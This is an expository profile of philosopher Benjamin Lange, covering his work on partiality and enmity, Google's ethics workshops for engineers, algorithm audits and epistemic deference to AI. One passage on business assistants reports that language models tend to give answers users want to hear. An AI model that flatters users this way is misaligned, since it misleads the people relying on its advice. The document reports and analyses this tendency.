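# Benjamin Lange: from moral philosophy at Oxford to AI ethics at LMU Munich

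## Studies in London and Oxford, and the ethics of partiality

Benjamin Lange is a moral philosopher who leads a junior research group in the ethics of artificial intelligence at LMU Munich and the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML). Much of his recent work concerns AI alignment and AI assistants. Alignment means making AI systems act in line with the interests and values they ought to serve, and assistants are conversational systems people use repeatedly for advice, work, learning or support. He came to both topics from an older question in moral philosophy about what people owe to their friends, families and enemies.

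### Degrees and first posts

Lange took a BSc in Philosophy, Logic and Scientific Method at the London School of Economics and then two graduate degrees at Oxford, according to his LMU Munich staff page, *Dr. Benjamin Lange*. The first was a BPhil (Bachelor of Philosophy), which is a two-year postgraduate degree despite its name. The second was a doctorate, which Oxford calls a DPhil but is listed as a PhD on his Munich pages. He took the BPhil at Lady Margaret Hall and the doctorate at St Anne's College, according to a University of Oxford profile.

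Few dates are available for these years. A University of Oxford talks listing names Lange as a speaker at a lunchtime session on 1 March 2017. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists a paper he published that year in the journal *Utilitas* on two rival theories of how to distribute benefits fairly. *Other-Sacrificing Options* (2020) still gives St Anne's as his address. In it, he thanks the philosophers Ralf Bader and Roger Crisp for extensive discussion, and he thanks both again in later papers.

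He then became a research fellow in ethics at LMU. At its Center for Ethics and Philosophy in Practice (ZEPP in German), he planned to turn ideas from business ethics and the ethics of technology into tools for organisations, according to ZEPP's *Ben Lange, PhD*. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Dietmar Harhoff on the Board of the new Center for Ethics* (2021) shows that the centre was brand new in July 2021, so his work there cannot have begun much earlier. The LMU fellowship overlapped with a visiting fellowship at the University of Hamburg and a visiting post at Google. *Ben Lange*, his profile at Principia, an advisory firm where he worked as an ethics advisor, lists all three as current.

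### The problem of partiality

Most people spend time on hobbies when they could do more good elsewhere, and most parents would help their own child before a stranger's. *The ethics of partiality* (Lange, 2022), a survey of the field, describes these as examples of partiality, which is special concern for oneself and for people with whom one has a personal relationship, such as friends and family. Partiality is hard to reconcile with theories that count everyone's interests equally, of which consequentialism is the usual example. If the right act is always the one with the best overall outcome, an evening spent playing the drums will often be unjustified. Lange writes that if theories of this kind cannot accommodate partiality, philosophers may have to look for different ones.

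Lange divides the subject into permitted and required partiality. An *option* is a permission to do less than the impartial best, for one's own sake or for the sake of someone close. For example, you may give yourself one unit of happiness rather than give a stranger five, though giving the stranger the five is also permissible. Requirements of partiality are *associative duties*. A parent might have to risk death to pull their own child from a river, but not to save a stranger. Common sense allows both options and associative duties. Shelly Kagan, whom Lange considers the most forceful sceptic, thinks that nobody can defend options.

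Associative duties attract objections from two sides. Nobody chooses their parents, so a grown child who must make sacrifices for them carries a burden they never agreed to. These duties may also harm outsiders. Lange imagines a society of three people in which A and B become friends. Whenever A can help only one of the others, A now favours B over C, who already lacks a friend. A common reply is that A owes B more without owing C any less. That may be right, but C still goes without A's help when A can't help both.

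Philosophers also disagree about whether partiality is basic or derived. Reductionists derive the duties of friendship from more general ones, such as keeping promises, repaying benefactors or protecting people whom one has made vulnerable. Their opponents hold that some duties of love do not derive from anything more general, and point out that someone who sits with a sick friend is thinking of the friend, not of a promise. Reductionists deny that motives show what justifies an act, and Lange considers the debate stuck. The derivation works less well for options, which leave people free to choose whether to be partial. Peter Railton argued that partial people may bring about the most good, but impartial morality would then require partiality and remove that freedom.

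Lange compares three accounts of what grounds partiality. The Project View, which goes back to Bernard Williams, grounds it in the projects that give a life its meaning. This explains permissions to be partial well but duties badly, since a drummer who gives up the drums wrongs nobody. The Relationship View grounds partiality in the special value of the friendship or marriage. Critics object that people who care for a friend are thinking of the friend, not the relationship. The Individuals View, which Simon Keller defends, locates the value in the friend and treats the relationship as a background condition that makes this value a reason for one particular person. The objection to Keller is that his view gives strangers no claim at all, when the puzzle was why their claim is weaker. Lange's own "A Project View of the Right to Parent" discusses how adults acquire rights over one particular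 child, and in a January 2025 paper listed by MCML's *Research Group Benjamin Lange*, he argued that moral parenthood is not gestational.

Lange ends the survey with topics that were then emerging, including relationships with AI and negative partiality. Negative partiality means giving less weight to the interests of people with whom one has a morally negative relationship, such as enemies.

### Discounting an adversary

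Lange had already defended negative partiality in 2020. He argued against the principle that people may sacrifice their own greater good for someone else's lesser good, but may not sacrifice another person's greater good in the same way. Douglas Portmore, among others, had taken this principle to be part of common sense. Lange accepts it for friends, so someone who can give either a benefit of 1 to one friend or a benefit of 5 to another, equally dear friend must give the 5. But he rejects it for adversaries, and he calls the permission to give an adversary's interests less weight an *other-sacrificing option*.

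Lange's argument has two steps, an intuition and an appeal to symmetry. The intuition comes from a case called Callous Colleague. Beth has been mean to her co-worker Ann for no good reason, and did not change when Ann tried to talk it over. Beth and a new colleague, Chloe, now both need help with a document. Helping either would take Ann the same short conversation, and Beth would gain somewhat more from it. Chloe has been just as unpleasant as Beth, but to other people, and she and Ann have never met. Lange thinks it is permissible for Ann to help Chloe instead of Beth. Since Chloe has behaved as badly as Beth, the reason can't be that nasty people deserve less. The remaining explanation is the history between Ann and Beth, which gives Ann, but not everyone else, a reason to favour Chloe.

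Lange argues for the symmetry by picturing relationships as distances in a "moral space". Friends and family are near, strangers mark the neutral point, and adversaries are farther away than strangers. Aid, trust, gratitude and cooperation bring people closer, while hindering, distrust, ingratitude and a refusal to cooperate push them away. If closeness permits favouring someone, then being more distant than a stranger should permit discounting them.

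Lange saw that this symmetry could prove too much. People have duties to favour their children, so symmetry seems to imply that they also have duties to treat adversaries worse, which he found implausible. He considered ways to avoid that result, but none satisfied him. He also doubted that the symmetry is exact. He suggests that you may treat a new friend's mild headache before a neighbour's severe cold, but you may not treat a neighbour's mild headache and leave a recent bully with a severe cold. In made-up numbers, a benefit of 1 to a friend might justify passing over a benefit of 5 to a stranger, while a benefit of 1 to a stranger justifies passing over a benefit of only 4 to an adversary.

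The discount must have a limit. If it kept growing, you could prefer a burden on your arch-enemy to a benefit for a stranger, a conclusion Lange called repugnant. He suggested that the permission might shrink towards zero at very great distances, or that separate constraints might rule out certain burdens. The first solution is odd, since the worst enemy would then get better treatment than a merely irritating one.

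### Eskens's reply and the later work on enmity

In a 2022 reply also titled *Other-Sacrificing Options*, published in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, Romy Eskens shares the intuition about Ann but denies that it has anything to do with enemies. Eskens argues that Ann's help is a favour to which neither colleague has a claim, and that people may hand out favours more or less as they like. You do nothing wrong if you bake a cake for your brother although an equally close friend would enjoy it more. But suppose that Beth and Chloe will each suffer an unfair demotion unless Ann helps, and that the boss will humiliate Beth in front of her co-workers but tell Chloe in private. Eskens thinks Ann ought to help Beth in this case. She grants that her intuition shifts again if Beth has been bullying and abusing Ann for weeks, though she suggests that Ann might then merely have an excuse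 for not helping, or that helping would damage her self-respect too much.

Eskens objects to the symmetry because two acts can mirror each other without both being permissible. Most people think it is permissible to create good lives but not, in general, to end bad ones. Favouring someone close also doesn't always depend on how they have behaved, since a parent may favour an infant. But discounting an adversary looks plainly wrong when they are only a rival for the same job, so if anything justifies it, it must be the adversary's wrongdoing. She also finds no negative counterpart for any of the three grounds, because hostile projects are not legitimate, hostile relationships are not worth having for their own sake, and losing a reason to treat someone better than a stranger is not a reason to treat them worse. Eskens suggests that people may discount those who wronged them to express resentment,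 much as they may favour benefactors to express gratitude.

In a later paper, *Partiality, Asymmetries, and Morality's Harmonious Propensity* (2023), Lange and Joshua Brandt, a philosopher then at the University of Toronto, cite Eskens as a critic in a note. They confine themselves to moderate stakes so that a freedom to hand out small goods arbitrarily cannot explain the verdicts. This answers the cake example but not the rest of her point, because they also assume that nobody is owed the benefits in question, and on her account that is what makes a benefit a favour. In one of their main examples, you decline to put a colleague who has publicly disparaged your spouse's work in touch with a marketing expert, and that introduction looks like a favour too.

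They have a better answer on gratitude. When a commuter finds a stranger's lost glasses, the stranger owes her thanks, and thanking her can settle the debt. Partiality to a friend is never settled like that. In an example of a bad encounter, Mara tells Nora at a function that everyone in advertising is a social parasite, and insists on it even more after learning that Nora works in marketing. Nora may be justified in keeping her distance from then on, even after a single meeting. If so, gratitude is a poor model for her response, which has no natural end. But friendship is not an exact model either, since one good encounter does not make a friend.

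By this point Lange and Brandt no longer treat discounting people's interests as a simple mirror image of favouring them. They argue that reciprocity strengthens the case for partiality in good relationships but weakens it in bad ones. For example, a student whom a bully mocks without provocation may discount the bully's interests more than two colleagues who have traded insults may discount each other's. They attribute such differences to a general principle that morality tends to preserve good relationships and dissolve bad ones. This principle is a possible explanation of why discounting should be weaker than favouring, which Lange had admitted in 2020 he could not explain.

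In 2020 Lange held that nobody is ever required to discount an adversary. Lange and Brandt allow that someone might be. They think it can even become permissible or required to burden an arch-enemy instead of benefiting a stranger, the conclusion Lange had called repugnant. Their example, a mild one for so strong a claim, is a blogger who promotes critics of a spouse's rival when the same space could have gone to an unknown scholar. LMU Munich lists a forthcoming paper by Lange on the subject, "Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Harm Our Enemies".

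Lange and Brandt give the question of grounds, on which Eskens was most critical, its fullest treatment in *The Enmity Relationship as Justified Negative Partiality*, a chapter that MCML dates to August 2025. They define enmity as a hostile relationship to which both sides have contributed, such as a feud between neighbours. They agree with Eskens, whom they do not cite, that projects cannot justify it. Suppose Celeste discovers that her best friend Sam has repeatedly broken a promise to keep an embarrassing story private. She owes Sam the same whether she quietly withdraws or makes harming Sam a goal of her life.

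The badness of the relationship does not justify enmity either. Whoever has done most of the wrong has the strongest reason to regret the relationship but the weakest excuse for treating the other person worse. Eskens took such failures to show that negative partiality lacks the kind of justification that friendship has. Lange and Brandt conclude instead that projects and the value of relationships do not justify the partiality of friendship either. That answers the charge of asymmetry, but it requires them to give up two of the three leading theories of partiality. They replace these with only a thin requirement that some relevant wrongdoing be present, which is close to Eskens's conclusion. Enmity is also an awkward test case for them, because their own 2023 argument implies that mutual hostility weakens each side's permission to treat the other worse, possibly until it is negligible.

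### Why friendship counts and hatred does not

If personal ties can justify unequal treatment, a racist may claim the same for loyalty to a race. In *Partiality and Meaning* (2024, in the journal's 2025 volume), Lange tries to find a principled way to distinguish the two. His Meaning View holds that a pursuit gives someone an option to be partial only if it makes their life meaningful. He takes his account of meaning from Robert Nozick, for whom a life gains meaning when a person gets beyond their own limits and connects with something of value outside themselves. The pursuit must therefore be objectively valuable, and the person must engage with it in the right way, for example by loving, caring, creating or cooperating.

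Friendship and love meet both conditions. Each person unites a wide range of experiences, beliefs, desires and emotions, which on Nozick's theory is a source of value, and friends connect with that value by caring for each other. Hatred and racism don't meet either condition, because their aims have no value and hostility is not a way of connecting with value. Lange's examples are a sadist who hurts people for the sake of it and a fascist group whose members share the aim of discriminating against others. An abusive partner also falls short, because although the victim is valuable, abuse does not connect the abuser with that value in the relevant way.

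Lange accepts that the view is revisionary, since "I just don't feel like it" is no longer a good enough reason to refuse a request. Someone absorbed in a chess book is perhaps permitted to ignore a stranger's small request, but someone who merely cannot be bothered is not. Counting blades of grass supports little or no partiality, however much a person enjoys it. Other cases remain difficult, such as that of an artist who neglects a family to create great works. Lange thinks the artist's option to do this may be much weaker than it seems, and that duties to the family may override it.

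Niko Kolodny, whom Lange quotes, raises a harder problem. Relationships add meaning to a life because they are already valuable, so appealing to meaning doesn't explain why these relationships are valuable and others are not. Lange answers with Nozick's idea that value lies in bringing complexity into a unity. But a fascist movement can be complex and tightly unified. It is excluded by the judgement that hostility and serious harm to others have no positive value, and a committed racist will not share that judgement.

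The Meaning View is also hard to reconcile with the papers on enemies. Lange uses it to explain why people may favour themselves, sacrifice their own interests and favour their friends, but not why they may discount an adversary. If only meaningful pursuits can support partiality, it is unclear what would entitle Ann to pass over Beth.

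## Ethics work with engineers at Google and other companies

### The visiting post at Google

Lange's visiting post at Google overlapped with his LMU fellowship and his advisory work for Principia, so he worked in industry and academia at the same time. LMU Munich now lists the Google post, on the Responsible Innovation and AI Ethics team, as a past position but gives no dates.

His papers help date his visit to Google. He gave a google.com address in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023), which Lange, Keeling and colleagues first posted in June 2023 and revised in October. A year later, *Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (2024), by Keeling, Lange and colleagues, listed only his Munich affiliations, so the visit had probably ended by then. The visit overlapped with his present job, since an undated University of Oxford profile has him leading the Munich group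 and visiting Google at the same time. He was group leader by February 2024, according to MCML's *Benjamin Lange at the “Digital Sensemaker”* (2024), a notice about a podcast on profit and ethics.

Jen Gennai founded Google's Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to put the company's AI Principles into practice, according to her Google staff profile, *Jen Gennai*. The team brought together experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, who worked with product teams to check that what Google built met its commitments, such as fairness, privacy and safety.

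The workshops Lange wrote about were instead meant to get engineers to do some of the ethical thinking themselves. Amanda McCroskery and Ben Zevenbergen created the programme. Lange and Geoff Keeling, a Google researcher, share first authorship of the paper that makes the philosophical case for it, and Lange has kept writing with Keeling and McCroskery since, including on accountability to users. He was also one of several dozen people who wrote *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length report led by Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind.

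### Why principles and reviews leave a gap

Technology changes faster than the law, so engineers often work in what the philosopher James Moor called a policy vacuum, where no rule exists yet or the rule is too general to settle the case. Lange and colleagues assume that companies are responsible in such cases for considering the effects of what they build. Their argument is about where in the company this should happen.

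They argue that at a company like Google, small and largely autonomous teams settle many design questions before an executive hears of them. These teams value simplicity, efficiency, scalability and elegance, and are good at trading these off against each other, but they have much less practice with ethical values. Individual engineers may care a great deal about the social effects of their work and still not know how to raise the subject without stalling the project.

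The usual controls don't address norms within a team. Review boards check projects against company principles, but mostly after a team has made its early choices. Ethics training reaches people individually, and each of them must then persuade colleagues. A norm can survive even when most of the team privately reject it, because nobody knows that the others do too. A moral imagination workshop brings the whole team together, preferably while the product is still an idea or a prototype. At the end, the team writes its own commitments. Lange and colleagues present the workshop as an addition to principles and reviews, and do not claim that it works better.

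### What happens in a workshop

Moral imagination, a term from the business ethicist Patricia Werhane, is the ability to notice that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views that reveal new options or considerations. The workshop described in the 2023 paper has four steps.

1. **Reflection.** The team members say which values they think drive their work and describe a world in which their technology has succeeded and is everywhere. They agree on the most important values, work out what these mean for their own product, and look for places where their current plans fall short.
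2. **Expansion.** Facilitators challenge this picture with a technomoral scenario, a story about a possible future in which a technology causes ethical trouble. They write it for the particular team, usually extending the logic of its technology five or ten years ahead, and end it on a cliffhanger. Participants argue the case in assigned roles. They also brainstorm harms and consider whose views they are missing.
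3. **Evaluation.** The team reasons through the conflicts it has found, using moral theories as tools for looking at a problem from several angles. Lange and colleagues think engineering culture is mostly consequentialist, so this step introduces considerations other than outcomes.
4. **Action.** The team turns its conclusions into "responsibility objectives", which can go into its quarterly goals or the document that specifies what a product must do.

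Facilitators do not lecture or promote one moral theory. By 2026 they had regrouped the steps into three phases over one or two days and recommended groups of 8 to 16 people.

### A scenario about rain

Keeling and colleagues published one complete scenario, "Intentional Rain", with instructions for running it. It is set in 2034, when a Dublin company working with the United Nations has learned to steer rain clouds by manipulating atmospheric pressure, and sends rain to Dryland, a country ruined by drought. Six weeks later, the downpours have washed away Dryland's topsoil and lowered its yields, and an area to the southeast gets far less rain than before. In neighbouring Beeland, the honeybee population has collapsed, the harvest is suffering, and the president declares that the country does not consent. The engineers can't tell whether the weather or their machine learning model is at fault.

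Participants prepare for a mock public hearing in the roles of Beeland's farmers, environmental activists, journalists, the company's engineers or a UN spokesperson. Each group makes an opening statement and questions the others. Afterwards the facilitator asks what mattered most to each party, where their interests conflicted, and what each ought to do now.

The notes for facilitators list the points a good discussion should reach. The company decided what the problem was without involving the people affected, which undermines the legitimacy of its solution. It could have started small and expanded only once it had evidence about side effects. It has also made whole populations dependent on it for their livelihoods, so a different way of deploying the technology might be better even if the rain worked perfectly.

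The fictional setting gives engineers some distance from their own product, and the lessons carry over easily to software that a company releases to millions of people at once. But none of the five roles represents the people of Dryland, who had pleaded for help and whom the project was meant to serve. Leaving them out of the hearing could easily make the case for stopping look stronger than it is. Facilitators can correct this, since the instructions encourage them to vary the roles and to ask whether participants did justice to each party.

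### Why engineers dismiss ethics

The method works only if engineers take it seriously, and some don't. Lange, Keeling and colleagues try to explain why in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, published in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* in November 2026. The study draws on more than 70 workshops held at Google between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. The 2023 paper already gave the total as over 50 in some passages and over 40 in others, so the programme seems to have slowed in its later years.

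They use "epistemic trust" to mean how credible, relevant and actionable engineers find a workshop, its facilitators and its content. In their model, good design produces trust, trust produces engagement, and engagement leads to better reasoning, firmer commitments and more follow-through. A failure mode is a mismatch between design and setting that disrupts this process.

The team used workshop documents, facilitators' notes and debriefs, and interviews. Lange conducted many of the interviews himself, speaking to facilitators and some participants, and observed ten workshops without taking part. The team then chose a varied set of well-documented workshops for close analysis, without reporting how many, and picked out "critical incidents", such as a discussion stalling or somebody passing responsibility to another department. They sorted these incidents under five dimensions of trust and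 checked the remaining workshops for the same patterns and for exceptions.

*Relevance* means that participants see a connection with their own work. It is lost when discussion of fairness never reaches a design choice, or when a scenario is set so far in the future that engineers no longer recognise their technology. Facilitators thought that tailoring the scenario was the most important factor in a workshop's success.

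*Inclusivity* means that everyone can speak and disagree. In one session a senior manager presented the project's ethics as a justification for decisions he had already made. He also posted his views in the shared chat while the others were supposed to be reflecting alone. The facilitators then began collecting written answers before anyone spoke, and called on junior members by name. By the afternoon junior engineers were openly challenging him.

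*Agency* means that participants treat the ethical questions as their own. It fails when they reply that something is a policy decision or a matter for the lawyers, or when facilitators spend too long on the history of philosophy.

*Authority* concerns whether the facilitators know what they are talking about. When one facilitator misdescribed the architecture of a team's system, several engineers visibly withdrew. The engineers re-engaged after a more technical colleague of the facilitator admitted the mistake and showed that the ethical point still held. Other teams did not recover from such errors.

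*Alignment* means that ethics supports the team's aims and is part of its plans. Teams close to a launch tended to see ethics as a luxury.

Nineteen of the 23 failure modes belong to a single dimension. The other four arise where two dimensions conflict, so a facilitator cannot fix them by doing more of everything. For example, a facilitator with a strong technical background gains authority but may accept the engineers' view of the problem too readily. Presenting ethics as good for the product makes it welcome but makes it harder to ask whether the team should build the product at all.

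The study derives nine design principles from these failures.

| Principle | What facilitators do | Main problem it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual tailoring | Build the session around the team's technology and users | Abstract or irrelevant discussion |
| Non-adversarial framing | Present the session as a joint inquiry | Participants who feel judged |
| Dual-expertise facilitation | Combine knowledge of ethics and of the technology | Technical mistakes and jargon |
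| Structured voice distribution | Share out speaking time and invite dissent | Dominant managers and hasty agreement |
| Deliberative ownership | Leave the answers to the team | Passivity and shifting of responsibility |
| Benevolent challenge | Question assumptions while acknowledging constraints | Questions that feel like attacks |
| Goal transparency | Agree on aims before the workshop | Conflicting expectations |
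| Artefact integration | Put commitments into existing planning documents | Insights that nobody acts on |
| Scenario method framing | Explain the purpose of the role play | Embarrassment or ridicule |

### What the study can establish

The study gives a believable account of how ethics workshops go wrong, but it cannot show that they work, because teams signed up voluntarily and there are no data on those that declined. If even willing teams become defensive, unwilling ones probably will too, but techniques that persuade willing teams may not persuade others.

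The authors include the programme's two creators and others who worked on it at Google. They analysed notes that the facilitators had mostly written about their own sessions, and they accept that they cannot rule out self-serving bias. Lange's observations and interviews help somewhat, although he had already co-written the case for the method. The coding also began with the five dimensions, so most of the failures could be expected to fit them.

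Another problem with the model is that a team's follow-up action counts both as a sign of alignment and as a result that trust is supposed to produce. If the same behaviour is evidence of both, the study can't show that one leads to the other.

Nobody measured whether the workshops changed products. Facilitators followed up with teams where they could, but not systematically. Lange and colleagues report that teams kept discussing commitments they had written into their planning documents, while workshops that ended in general discussion usually left little trace. Continued discussion does not show that a product changed. In one case a corporate restructuring made a team's objectives obsolete, leaving a presentation and an internal website that other teams took an interest in. The 2023 paper had announced research to measure how well the method worked, but three years later the authors still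 described their principles as hypotheses. In September 2025 Zevenbergen, who had by then left Google, was less cautious when he presented the method to scientists. The abstract in Berkeley Lab's *From Lab to Lifeworld* (2025) describes it as "tried and tested".

Even a proven workshop would have limits, as the 2026 study acknowledges. The facilitators work for the same company as the engineers, and no team can by itself resolve a conflict between the company's profits and the public interest.

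### Audits by outsiders

Lange has also worked on algorithm audits, in which independence is essential. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by Lam, Davidovic, Lange and colleagues, sets out how an outside auditor should check an algorithm. All six authors were affiliated with BABL AI, an audit firm in Iowa City, and had already used the framework in practice. A New York City law of 2021 requires bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion, but auditors had no agreed procedure.

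Their model is the financial audit, which assures investors that a company's accounts follow the accounting rules. In a "criterion audit", an independent auditor decides whether a particular system meets public criteria derived from a law or standard. Each criterion must be precise enough for the auditor to reach a clear verdict on the evidence. Auditors need standardised training and accreditation, and at least part of the result must be public. The company may pay for the audit, as companies do in finance, if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. One possible safeguard is a ban on selling other services to the same client.

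An auditor can test the system directly or examine the tests and procedures of the company that runs it. Lam and colleagues base their procedure on the second approach. They argue that it is more efficient when a company has its own audit team, and that auditors who run the tests themselves may not judge them impartially. They concede that direct testing may better protect against rubber-stamping. This is a serious drawback of their approach, because an auditor who relies on the company's documents may miss whatever the company failed to test or record.

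A pass certifies only that the system met the listed criteria. For a hiring tool, these may concern how the company assessed disparate impact, meaning worse results for some groups than for others. A tool could pass and still be a poor way to choose employees, or cause harms that the law does not mention. A risk assessment looks for such harms and produces an open-ended list instead of a verdict. In a 2022 paper listed by PhilPeople, Lange and four co-authors had argued that assessments by contractors working for a company were still the main way to study an algorithm's social effects, partly because regulation was so unsettled.

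### Ethicists and AI assistants inside firms

In a chapter of *Beyond the Ivory Tower*, Lange (2025) discusses what an ethicist can add once a company has complied with the law. He argues that ethicists are most useful where the law gives no definite answer, and that they help by strengthening an organisation's awareness of ethical issues, its deliberation and decision-making, and its commitment to act. The Google workshops were meant to build the same abilities, so the chapter extends their rationale to business in general. The lack of evidence about results is therefore a problem for the chapter's argument too.

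Companies now also get advice from AI assistants, whose answers tend to reflect particular social, political or ethical biases. Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025) call this tendency the assistant's "perspective" in *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts*. It comes mainly from the training data and from the developer's choices in fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model responds. Because employees tend to trust automated advice too much, an assistant's perspective may influence a firm more than any one colleague's would. The authors, who include staff of Boston Consulting Group and Google, conclude that a firm should choose this perspective deliberately, either by picking a suitable product or by having the model fine-tuned.

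They describe three ways of doing so. A supportive assistant reinforces the firm's mission, an adversarial one tests it for weaknesses, and a diverse one brings in the views of other people with a stake in the firm's decisions. The supportive kind is the most obvious choice for a manager, but it is also obviously risky. Language models already tend to produce answers that users want to hear, and if the leadership puts speed before customers' safety, a supportive assistant may help everyone do the same.

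## The research group in Munich and its work on trusting and using AI

### The group and its place at LMU

In Germany, a junior research group lets a researcher with a doctorate but no professorship pursue their own research programme and supervise doctoral students. Lange's group belongs to LMU's Professorship of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the philosopher Sven Nyholm holds. The federal research ministry funds the group through MCML, according to LMU Munich's *Junior Research Group in AI Ethics*. MCML, a joint centre of LMU and the Technical University of Munich, began in 2018 as a temporary project and later won permanent funding from the federal government and Bavaria.

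Lange probably took over the group on 1 September 2023. LMU Munich's *The Ethics of AI Governance*, the page for the group's main project, gives the dates "9.1.2023 - 9.1.2029". The first date is more plausibly 1 September, in the American format, than 9 January, in the German one, because MCML was still looking for junior group leaders in February 2023. He had the title by 26 January 2024, when MCML used it in *Benjamin Lange Featured in NZZ* (2024).

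ELLIS, a European network for AI research, carried the 2023 advertisement under the title *Junior Research Group Leaders*. The advertisement offered a free choice of research agenda and two doctoral students funded by MCML. The post was for three years and could be extended after an evaluation. If Lange's contract followed these terms, MCML has presumably extended it, since he still leads the group.

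Lange's current doctoral students are Anna-Maria Brandtner and Jesse de Jesus de Pinho Pinhal. MCML reports that Brandtner won a best paper award at a Yale symposium in October 2026 for research on the ethics of AI text detection. Lara Maszynski, a former member of the team, helped organise the group's two conferences in 2024.

In September 2024, academics and people from industry met in Munich for two days to discuss generative AI and conversational agents. The programme in MCML's *The Ethics of Generative AI & Conversational Agents* (2024) includes Lange's co-author Geoff Keeling on advanced AI assistants, Michael Klenk on manipulation, and Jana Sedlakova on conversational AI in mental healthcare. Lange later published a reply to a paper by Sedlakova and colleagues.

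In October 2024, the group and Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, now an institute, where Lange is a research fellow, organised a workshop on AI and partiality, Lange's older subject. Its topics, according to PhilEvents' *Partiality, Relationships, and AI*, included whether people may favour an AI that acts as their friend, and whether the AI may favour them in return. Munich and Oxford now hold such meetings every year. Lange and his student assistant, Johannes Reisinger, organised the third in July 2026. Everyone read the papers beforehand, and a commentator responded to each draft.

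### When to defer to an AI system

People often accept claims from doctors, lawyers and auditors that they cannot check themselves. Philosophers call it epistemic deference when someone accepts a claim because it comes from a source they consider reliable. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2024), a paper for a conference in Crete, Lange discusses when people should defer to AI systems.

He first argues that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities. He borrows Christoph Jäger's definition, on which an authority is in a much better position than you to reach the truth in some domain, and is able and prepared to help you reach it. You must also correctly believe this about it. Some philosophers add that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons, which would probably rule out AI. Lange thinks AI systems already serve as authorities, and takes this as evidence against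 these added requirements.

Preemptionism is the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons for or against a claim, not merely add to them. Linda Zagzebski defends it for human authorities. The main argument for it appeals to track records. Suppose an AI system and a radiologist each judge whether 100 scans show cancer, and the system gets 95 right and the radiologist 85. There are only two possible answers for each scan, so whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The system is therefore right in ten more of these disagreements than the radiologist. If she sometimes sides with herself but can't tell when she is right, she will on average do worse than if she had always deferred to the system.

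But the argument depends on her being unable to tell when the system is wrong. Suppose they disagree in 16 cases, of which the system gets 13 right and she gets 3 right. If she could recognise those three, she would overrule the system only there and be right in 98 cases, more than either would get right alone. So the dispute is largely about whether people can recognise the cases in which they know better.

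Lange rejects preemptionism for AI, citing three objections that philosophers have raised against it for human authorities. He thinks each is stronger for AI. One is that authorities are fallible and may not know something the layperson knows. When an AI system has an excellent record and hidden reasoning, users may assume that it has already considered everything, which Lange calls an "AI infallibility bias".

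Jennifer Lackey also objects that preemptionism can trap people in communities that trust the wrong authorities. Lange argues that human experts can reveal their unreliability through hesitation or bad logic, while AI systems lack such signs and may control what else their users see. His argument is more convincing for a system that only returns a score than for a chatbot, which can hedge, contradict itself and offer reasons, though those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

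The remaining objection is that people who abandon their own reasons need something to replace them. A doctor who drops her own reasoning and accepts an unexplained diagnosis does not understand that diagnosis.

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which an AI system's output is a *contributory reason* that the user weighs together with their own. Users should normally defer to a system with a well-established advantage, but should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

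1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

For example, the radiologist may know that an old operation left a scar where the system reports a tumour. If the system never had the patient's history, she has a good reason not to defer to it.

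The rule is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. If none of the four situations arises, the user defers, and it is unclear what their own reasons then contribute. A preemptionist can also stop deferring to an authority who is biased or is speaking outside their field. The two views differ most clearly in the fourth situation, which is also the hardest to recognise, because users of an opaque system must guess what it took into account. Lange suggests giving the system the missing information and asking again, or weighing one's own reasoning against its conclusion. The first option works well with a chatbot but not with a system that accepts only images.

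Lange claims several advantages for his view. One is that it gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral values such as accountability: somebody has to notice when one of the four situations arises. Another is that it explains why people can be right to distrust a system that hasn't been shown to be reliable.

He also thinks the view helps prevent experts from losing their skills, but this is less convincing. The rule requires doctors to stay good at spotting exceptions without giving them much practice, because on most days they will rightly defer to the system. Exceptions will also become rarer as the system improves.

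In 2024 Lange thought few AI systems met his requirements, though some narrow medical imaging systems came close. AI has become much more accurate since then, but his requirements also included continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to notice when they should stop deferring.

### A chatbot in place of a therapist

Sedlakova and colleagues argued in 2025 that conversational AI cannot meet the conditions for epistemic trust in therapy. Lange agrees in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* (2026), but points out that patients will treat what a chatbot tells them as a reason anyway. He therefore considers how patients, clinicians and designers should respond, and argues that it can be rational to give a chatbot's answers some weight without trusting the chatbot. In this *calibrated deference*, the weight depends on the context and is proportional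 to how reliable the system has proved.

Lange argues that preemptionism is especially bad in therapy because therapy is supposed to develop self-knowledge, critical reflection and the ability to integrate one's reasons. Patients who let a chatbot's verdict replace their own reasons stop exercising these abilities.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her sister is manipulating her. The chatbot replies that the behaviour she describes is typical of manipulation and that she should see less of her sister. If she treated this answer as preemptive, she would set aside her own view of her sister and follow the advice.

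Calibrated deference requires her to consider how good a basis the chatbot had for its answer. It had only her side of the story, and nobody has shown that it can judge families on that basis. She also remembers that she never told it her sister lost her job in the spring and has been leaning on everyone since. Her therapist, too, sees the quarrels differently. The chatbot's answer therefore gives her reason to reconsider the relationship, but not enough reason to withdraw from it. She could have given much more weight to an answer about whether nausea is common in the first weeks on an antidepressant, because chatbots can be tested on factual questions like that.

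If she simply adopted the chatbot's verdict about the sister, she would be no better at understanding the next quarrel, even if the verdict were right.

But calibration requires a track record, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish one for questions like hers, on which even therapists may disagree. Many people also seek therapy because they misjudge themselves. A depressed man convinced that his friends despise him has plenty of reasons to reject a chatbot's more accurate view. A clinician can help him see that these reasons are weak, but if he is alone with the chatbot, the advice to keep weighing his own reasons may make things worse.

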